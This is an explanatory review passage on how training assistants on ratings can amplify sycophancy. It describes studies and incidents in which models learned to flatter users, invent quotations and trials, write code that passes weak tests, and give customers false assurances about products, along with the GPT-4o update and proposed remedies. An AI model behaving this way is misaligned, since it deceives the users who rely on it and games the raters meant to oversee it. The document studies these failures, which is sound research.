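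Labels could match the human majority perfectly and still be invalid. The people who labeled paltering could not see what the assistant had left out. A judge that had information about the fund's risks and flagged every reply that concealed them would often disagree with the majority, and the validation would count these correct answers as errors. The scenarios record which drawbacks the assistant had information about, so researchers could check both people and models against that record instead of against each other.

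## What models learn when trained on ratings

Optimization can turn a small bias in the reward into a conspicuous habit, as it did with the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models, because the highest-scoring responses tend to have the most of whatever the reward overvalues.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

The simplest form of optimization, best-of-N, keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 4,096 attempts at each falsehood. Suppose the reward is the sum of a response's true quality and its stylistic appeal, and that these are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 64 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response's reward is on average 2.34 × √2 ≈ 3.31 points above the mean. Quality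 and appeal each contribute half of that gain, or about 1.66 points. Selecting on quality alone would raise quality by 2.34 points.

A biased reward can therefore improve quality and distort style at the same time. Here the developer gets 71% of the available improvement in quality and an equally large increase in appeal. With a weaker bias, the developer loses much less quality, but the effect on style is still visible. If appeal counts only 0.3 times as much as quality, the winning response gains about 2.2 in quality and 0.67 in appeal, so its style is more appealing than that of three quarters of ordinary responses.

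Reinforcement learning changes the model itself instead of choosing among its responses, but the effect is similar. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the usual training objective, which raises the reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If all responses with a flaw get one reward and all responses without it get another, their result reduces to

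odds of the flaw after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

where β measures how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose raters prefer a response with an invented trial 60% of the time, which gives it a reward 0.41 higher. An assistant that invents a trial in 10% of its responses before training will do so in 14% when β is 1, 36% when β is 4 and 74% when β is 8, although the raters' preference hasn't changed. An assistant that never invents trials won't start, because the formula only multiplies the odds it begins with.

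Training may not increase a flaw even if raters usually prefer it, because in practice rewards vary among responses of the same kind. Suppose agreeable responses beat nine in ten corrections 60% of the time, but lose 99% of the time to the remaining tenth, which are outstanding. Agreeable responses win 54% of comparisons overall, yet corrections have a slightly higher average reward because the outstanding ones score so far above everything else. Light optimization would then make the assistant less agreeable. Strong optimization can also increase a flaw that raters usually reject, if it finds a few very persuasive falsehoods that score higher than any correction.

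Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the chosen responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

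Optimization therefore helped on most of these prompts. The experiment also doesn't show that raters caused the preference for agreement on the rest. A reward model may score a wrong answer higher because its raters liked agreement, or because it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to trivia questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is larger when people rate responses to their own prompts, as on Arena, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves, but the researchers didn't test this.

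They also derive a penalty that would prevent amplification. In the example, subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every response with an invented trial would cancel the effect exactly. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect invented trials, and the assistant might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The models it tested are now obsolete, and later criticism has weakened its main conclusion, but it is still the best-known experiment on the question.

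In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average.

The researchers trained models with three different rewards, then asked people to judge whether responses from before and after training were correct. The table shows how often people judged wrong responses to be correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

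| Task and training reward | Before training | After training | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the programming reward on simple tests instead of ratings. They chose simple tests because people in a pilot usually wrote two or three of them. The test results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

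For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per response and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. After training, overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. When the reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

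Carelessness can't explain the rise, since evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' responses. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which hardly anyone can read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely partly on how plausible the argument sounded, as people giving ordinary preference ratings often do. An expert given an afternoon might have caught many more of the errors.

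#### Invented evidence and hidden bugs

The question-answering model invented evidence before and after training, but more convincingly after. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with what Wen and colleagues class as fabricated quotations about economic studies. An evaluator accepted the answer because of the "statement and statistics". A reader could have caught this false authority without looking anything up, because the figures described gains to the British and American economies. Even if they were real, they wouldn't show that publishers would earn more.

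The trained model also selected real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the earlier model, which sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Some of its arguments contained subtler errors about cause and effect than the earlier model's. Wen and colleagues give examples of these behaviors but don't count how often each occurred, so it isn't clear which accounts for most of the rise in approval.

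The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness, measured against the true answer or the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong responses rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards caused the larger rise, although the comparison is weaker evidence on the question-answering task, where the correctness reward did not encourage more convincing arguments.

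#### What the models couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering experiments. First, the software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so the assistant usually had to guess. Second, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage, so they could score a guess only on whether it sounded right.

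When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that can't learn which answer is correct can still raise its reward by arguing better for whichever one it picks.

The critics then repeated the experiment that used a general reward model trained on people's preferences, this time with a newer model that could reason before answering. They gave both this model and the reward model the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement.

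Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also didn't rerun the experiment with the other question-answering reward, which had the same flaw. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics doubt that this explains most of the rise in approval. Their criticism therefore weakens the programming result least, but that result concerns a reward based on weak tests.

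A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that companies with less computing power may have to do this. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

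Hiding the passage from raters is reasonable, though the paper should have explained the choice. Someone who rates an answer that cites an invented clinical trial usually hasn't seen the medical literature either. Hiding the passage from the assistant is harder to defend, because then even a perfect rater couldn't teach it to answer correctly. The increase in approval that Wen and colleagues measured is still real, although the critique changes the explanation for it. The experiment supports the claim that models become more persuasive when both they and their raters lack the information needed to determine what is true, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training on ratings has the same effect.

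### A shopping assistant that always said yes

In the training experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, the assistant did have access to the facts. It advised a customer who was choosing between three products and needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, though the table left some unspecified. The customer could see at most the prices.

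Liang and colleagues created three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. A language model classified what the assistant told the customer. The table gives the share of Llama-3-8b's responses that said the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
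|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged over the three conditions, the assistant correctly reported the contents of its table 71% of the time before training and 44% of the time after. An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. In one conversation, the trained assistant said that all three microwaves had a quick-start button and then recommended the cheapest, although the table didn't specify whether that one had the button.

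Evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained assistant's responses, which the paper describes as an increase of 48%. Training doesn't seem to have erased the assistant's knowledge of the products, since its answers to direct questions about whether a product had a feature deteriorated much less than its advice to customers.

All four rhetorical flaws the paper tracks also became more common, with the largest increases for paltering (57.8%) and unverified claims (55.6%). These figures are less reliable than those in the table because they depend on o3-mini's labels, which matched people's judgements unevenly. The increases were much smaller outside the shop, at about 4% to 10% in scenarios about politics and other kinds of advice.

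Paltering also became more closely linked to bad purchases after training. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. The regression doesn't prove that paltering caused the bad purchases, since paltering may have been most common when the cheapest product was unsuitable.

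#### Who gave the ratings

The ratings that trained these models came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. The models are from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group. Llama played the customer, reading conversations with two shops' chatbots and choosing the service it rated more satisfactory. Its input left out the hidden features, so it couldn't tell a false assurance from a true one. The researchers collected 11,000 of these choices and used 10,000 for training.

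To check the simulated customer against real people, the study had 30 people each choose between the two shops in ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are very few. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

Better evidence comes from a test of the finished assistant, in which a hundred people shopped with a version of Llama-3-8b trained on the immediate ratings and chose their questions from a short menu. They rated its service 3.74 out of 5 on average, but 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The paper reports that 64% regretted their decision. The study didn't compare this model with the untrained one, so it can't show that training made customers worse off. It does show that people, like the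 simulated customer, give good ratings to false assurances they can't check, which is why the paper proposes delaying the feedback.

The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a model trained to satisfy a judge who can't see the facts may start to make false claims, even when it has the facts itself. Real customers in this shop would probably teach it something similar. The experiment's figures are often taken to show more, but the rise from 20.9% to 84.5% isn't an estimate of what human ratings would do, because professional raters with access to the feature table could mark down every false claim.

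### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that involved ratings from real users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

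OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May is less definite and lists several changes in the same update, including the reward based on users' thumbs ratings, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

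This is a plausible explanation, since a modest change in the weight of one reward can reverse the overall effect. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering response and the thumbs reward adds 2. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, the response loses 0.1 points overall (0.7 × −1 + 0.3 × 2). At 40%, it gains 0.2. Anything else that dilutes the main reward could have the same effect.

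But the episode can't show that the ratings were responsible, because OpenAI made all the changes at once. To separate their effects, the company would have to train versions of the model with some of the changes and not others, and it has published no such comparison. Even three changes can be combined in eight ways, and OpenAI lists three "among others". If removing only the thumbs reward had made the sycophancy disappear, that would show the reward was necessary, but it might not have been enough without the other changes.

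The evidence that users' ratings failed to catch the sycophancy before release is much stronger. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

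OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These promises show what the company thought had gone wrong, but they aren't evidence that the new process works.

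Chandna and colleagues distinguish this case from training on the judgements of paid raters, who have less reason than a user to reward flattery about the user's business plan.

### What training on ratings improves

Assistants also learn useful things from ratings, which is why developers such as NVIDIA still train on them. OpenAI says even thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

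These gains are hard to measure because developers often use more ratings to do it. The shopping assistant would look like a great success by that standard. Wen and colleagues make the same point about companies that train on public feedback and then advertise their models' scores on it. To show convincingly that a model has improved, developers need a standard that the raters didn't set.

The rise from 49% to 72% in the repeated question-answering experiment meets this requirement, because readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. The reward model had learned from general preferences, not from an answer key, yet optimizing its scores made the assistant more accurate. Part of the gain came from the underlying language model, which could presumably read the passage and recognize a good argument before it was trained on ratings. The experiment doesn't show how much the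 ratings added.

If training makes a model more accurate, people can also end up accepting fewer wrong answers, even if the wrong answers are more convincing. In the original experiment, people's approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Suppose it changed in the same way in the repeated experiment. Of every 100 answers, 51 would be wrong before training, and people would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and people would accept about 20. Approval of wrong answers would have to reach 85% for people to accept as many as before training. If accuracy had stayed at 49%, as it roughly did in the original experiment, people would have accepted about 36 wrong answers after training.

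## Tests of ways to make ratings more reliable

A rater may prefer the vitamin answer with the invented trial because of random error, a bias toward confident tone that most people share, a lack of knowledge needed to check the trial, or an ill-defined question that lets them take "better" to mean "friendlier". A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Larger panels reduce random error, filtering removes erratic raters, experts bring knowledge, and style control adjusts for features that researchers have measured. Researchers have also tried clearer criteria, training, AI assistance, later ratings and LLM judges.

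### Specific criteria and written reasons

Asking raters about particular qualities should help when they disagree about what "better" means. Requiring them to justify a choice might also discourage them from picking whichever response looks more impressive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Social Arena*. They had 15 models play characters in invented social situations, such as a meeting between two former colleagues, one of whom has become much more successful. Each model analysed what the characters were thinking and feeling, then wrote the next character's reply. At least three paid raters compared each pair of outputs.

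The raters gave separate verdicts on nine qualities, including how well each model understood the characters' emotions and how appropriately its character behaved. The guidelines told them to prefer a correct inference about someone's mental state to a wrong one, whatever the wrong one's other merits, and to count invented details as factual errors. Raters had to support each verdict with something specific from the outputs and could not use vague praise such as "clearer". Reviewers checked a sample of every batch and discarded the work of raters who passed less than 75% of the checks.

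The winning response was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons, whereas length had the largest weight of any style feature in the early Arena votes. But no group of raters judged the same outputs without the criteria or the written reasons, so the result can't show that either one reduced a preference for length. Wang and colleagues note that role-play outputs tend to be short. The role-play task alone could account for the result, because their instructions limited each reply to one to three sentences and a longer line of dialogue isn't more thorough in the way a longer explanation can be.

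Irrelevant factors influenced these raters too. They chose response B in 43.63% of votes and response A in 39.23%, so B won 52.7% of the votes that picked a winner. If the researchers assigned positions at random, position had a larger effect than length, despite the written reasons. Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests that a written reason may have little to do with the choice.

Agreement was also modest. All three raters gave the same verdict 39.18% of the time, and exactly two did so 52.54% of the time. The paper compares the first figure with the 6.25% expected if raters chose at random among the four labels (A, B, both good, both poor). But these raters used A and B much more than the other two labels, and random choices in those proportions would produce full agreement about 14% of the time. On average, two raters agreed about 57% of the time (39.2% + 52.5%/3), against about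 36% by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.3. Several studies that asked for a single overall preference found higher agreement. Social judgement may be unusually hard, but detailed criteria clearly don't guarantee agreement. The mismatched-response test also gives reason to doubt that raters judge each question separately.

### Training people to spot fallacies

A rater who can't recognize a hasty generalization won't mark a response down for it. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches people about fallacies by arguing with them. The learner defends a flawed political argument, for example that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor breaks the argument into its claim, its evidence and the unstated assumption that connects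 them, here that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. It then uses Socratic questioning, first asking for any missing evidence and then questioning the assumption, and offers a rebuttal only when the learner's argument is complete.

Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and an ordinary chatbot instructed to teach the same lesson. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the ordinary chatbot 3.35. Ten said LFTutor stayed focused on the fallacy, and six noticed that the ordinary chatbot was easier to persuade.

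Shi and colleagues didn't test whether participants could later find fallacies in new texts or rated chat responses differently. The evidence for this kind of training is therefore itself a set of helpfulness ratings, which people gave right after a conversation, before they could find out whether it had taught them anything.

Training raters in logic may bring only a modest benefit. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* had read only a brief introduction to fallacies, yet they rated fallacious comments well below sound ones when they believed an AI had written the comments. Many raters may already recognize common fallacies when they look for them, in which case a reminder to look could work as well as a course. Training in logic also won't help raters discover that a cited trial never took place.

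### Help from an AI model

AI help may give a rater information they lack, but it may also lead them to a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI help in *Confirmation bias* and published their main hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most participants would not know the answers. Each question had two options. The model, now obsolete, was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

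In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with the model, and answered again. Before the discussion, half of them read two arguments by the model, one for each option. The researchers hoped this would stop people from settling on an answer too early.

Participants were right 55% of the time before any help. After help, accuracy was 73% for those who had read both arguments and 69% for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

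Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a rater's usefulness, though. Someone who always accepts the model's answer never catches a mistake, so their ratings can't be used to train the model to stop making it. On questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't. The paper found no corresponding loss on the other questions, so the four-point overall difference must have come almost entirely from the quarter that the model got wrong, which implies a gain of about 16 points on those. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, so someone should repeat it. Reading both arguments also made people trust the model less, and because the model was usually right, the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

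The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model had originally got the question wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. If the model had been wrong more consistently, participants would have had fewer clues to the right answer.

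#### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people much better working conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They did about 20 minutes of online research per question and earned $17.50 for each one. All saw the model's answer and its reasoning before they began. Half also received a list of points to check, which the model had written and ranked by importance.

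Participants were 73% accurate with the list of suggested checks and 74% accurate without it. The list made results worse by a small but statistically significant amount among the first participants. It made no clear difference among later ones, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. This was partly because the advice was weak, as experts thought only about 40% of the checks were likely to help.

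People also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a rater who confirms three true statements in a response may then trust a fourth that is false.

The scores in the group without the list also suggest that people relied on the model. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The actual standard deviation was four, so people tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, as they would if they often adopted the model's answer. Differences in difficulty between questions could have had a similar effect.

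Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers lowered the scores of good researchers, but developers should take the possibility seriously. Raters are in the same position as the 106 participants, because they always read a response before they check it. Comparing two responses may help protect raters if the responses disagree, because they then see a case for each side.

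These results are less optimistic than an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from that experiment and found that people did worse on factual questions after longer conversations. Some of the earlier benefit may have come from people answering what they already knew and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

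### Rating after the outcome

The shopping assistant that learned to give false assurances received its ratings before customers knew whether their purchases were suitable. Liang and colleagues also trained a version on ratings that came after the outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). It works as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products.
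2. The customer buys one of them or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. After going through this with two shops, the customer chooses the service it prefers, taking the outcomes into account.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices, with or without a separate reward model.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, as it did for the immediate ratings. In the main experiments it also generated the outcomes, so the purchases, their consequences and the ratings were all simulated.

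The delay changes which behaviour is rated higher. Suppose that none of the three products has the feature the customer needs. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0 on the paper's scale. A dishonest one leads the customer to expect the full value of 1, but the unsuitable purchase is worth −1. If ratings match these values, the dishonest chatbot scores one point higher than the honest one immediately and one point lower after the delay. Raising the customer's hopes no longer helps the chatbot, because the delayed rating depends on what the product actually does.

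The researchers then compared two groups of a hundred real people. One group used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other used the assistant trained on delayed ratings. Both groups rated the service before and after learning whether their purchases met their requirements.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
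| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants similar immediate ratings, although one assistant led to much better decisions. People who made good decisions with that assistant tended to rate it higher straight away, but the researchers found no significant relationship between decisions and immediate ratings for the other assistant. The validity of a rating can therefore depend on how honest the rated model is.

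The test used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so people who asked the same assistant the same question saw the same answer. The results therefore depend more on the ten scenarios than the reported significance tests imply, but chance in the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain differences this large.

The effects extended a little beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding invented information was 0.44 for the untrained model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones.

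Delayed ratings in the human test could miss one kind of error, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would not find out that they had missed a good purchase. Such feedback therefore penalizes false promises about a product more reliably than false warnings against buying one.

The simulation must also get the outcome right. This is easy when a table lists every television's resolution. For the vitamin question, the simulator would have to know whether vitamin C prevents colds, and a developer with a reliable source on that could use it to check the response directly. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do limited harm because the assistant can't influence them. That removes the incentive to mislead the rater, but a simulator that consistently overrates vitamin C would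 still reward the wrong answer. Using real outcomes would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to wait for them and persuade users to report them. A user's cold may also clear up for reasons unrelated to the advice.

### Replacing people with LLM judges

An LLM judge can apply the same instructions to millions of responses without getting tired or bored, which reduces some kinds of random error. A capable model also has more factual knowledge than most raters. But if one model judges everything, its biases affect every comparison, whereas different people's quirks partly cancel out.

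*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges, including several reward models, for 12 biases. They used pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 for which people had chosen the better one. In most tests of style, they rewrote the worse response to add an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as extra length, a citation, a confident tone or flattery, and toned down the same feature in the better response. Other tests changed the order of the responses or added a claim that most people preferred the worse one.

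Depending on the judge, these changes turned between 10.2% and 42.4% of correct verdicts into wrong ones. Length, attractive formatting and position persistently caused errors, and all three are also associated with human votes. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were generally less affected. Accuracy on the original pairs did not predict robustness well. Two reward models were both right about 83% of the time, but the changes overturned 11% of one's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

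The lower figures probably exaggerate the bias, because some close verdicts change for no reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most robust judge, went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. These net figures may understate the bias, since Zhou and colleagues kept only rewritten pairs that another strong model still judged correctly. Training judges on similar altered pairs reduced the biases, but this method requires the developer to know which biases to include.

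#### Persuasive language and plausible explanations

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because persuasive language doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language, including appeals to authority and sympathy, to incorrect solutions. All 14 judge models were susceptible to some degree, and average scores rose by as much as 8%. Larger models were not much less susceptible, and prompts designed to counter the persuasion only partly helped. The judges are now obsolete and many of the increases were small, but an assistant in training could exploit even a small increase.

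*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect 14 models' judgments of proposed answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The models judged each answer both alone and with an explanation supporting it. Explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and an ordinary justification had about as much effect as a deliberately persuasive argument.

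Overall accuracy reflected little of this change. Without explanations, the average judge rejected about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 64 of the 84 correct ones, for 105 right verdicts. With ordinary justifications, the average judge rejected only 29 wrong answers but accepted 73 correct ones, for 102 right verdicts. The judges had become more willing to accept any answer, but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong. This should matter most in comparisons where only one of the two responses comes with a good explanation.

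Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. Both rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna rejected fewer on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges and having them solve the problem first, but these measures gave limited protection that varied between models.

LLM judges are therefore swayed by length, polish, confident claims and plausible explanations, as people are. These experiments measured how much the judges' ratings changed, but not whether people's ratings of the same responses would have changed less. Models seem to avoid some human weaknesses. Their ratings of fallacious comments hardly changed when a label said a human wrote them, and in the study of sponsored books they applied a detailed codebook about as consistently as the researchers who wrote it.

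Models did much worse on the social situations in *Social Arena*. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the experts' verdict in 43% to 45% of 152 cases, while individual human raters agreed with it in 84%. If the experts chose response B as often as the ordinary raters did, a program that always answered "B" would have done about as well as the models.

### The remedies compared

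The table compares these remedies with larger panels and style control. Any prices in the cost column are based on what the researchers paid.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More raters per comparison | Random error | Averages of many ratings are stable | Pay for each extra rating | Errors that raters share remain |
| Style control | Shared bias towards measured features | Rankings change, with no clear gain in agreement with benchmarks | Low | Can remove credit for real quality |
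| Specific criteria and written reasons | Ill-defined question | Longer response won 51.05% of the time, with no comparison group | About $7.50 per vote, including recruitment and training | Short texts may explain the result, and agreement was modest |
| Training in fallacies | Missing knowledge | Learners rated the tutor 4.15 against 3.35, with no test of detection | Raters' time | Doesn't expose invented sources |
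| AI arguments for both answers | Missing knowledge and early commitment to one answer | 73% accuracy against 69%, not significant, but better when the model was wrong | £18.16 per person for a session with four questions | Harder if the model is consistently wrong |
| AI list of points to check | Missing knowledge | 73% accuracy against 74% | $17.50 per question | Confidence in wrong answers rose after research |
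| Delayed feedback | Missing knowledge of the outcome | Regret of 23% against 64% in an invented shop | Low if simulated, slow if real | Needs correct outcomes and can miss lost opportunities |
| LLM judge | Random error and some missing knowledge | Irrelevant changes overturned 10–42% of correct verdicts | Low per verdict | One model's biases affect every comparison |
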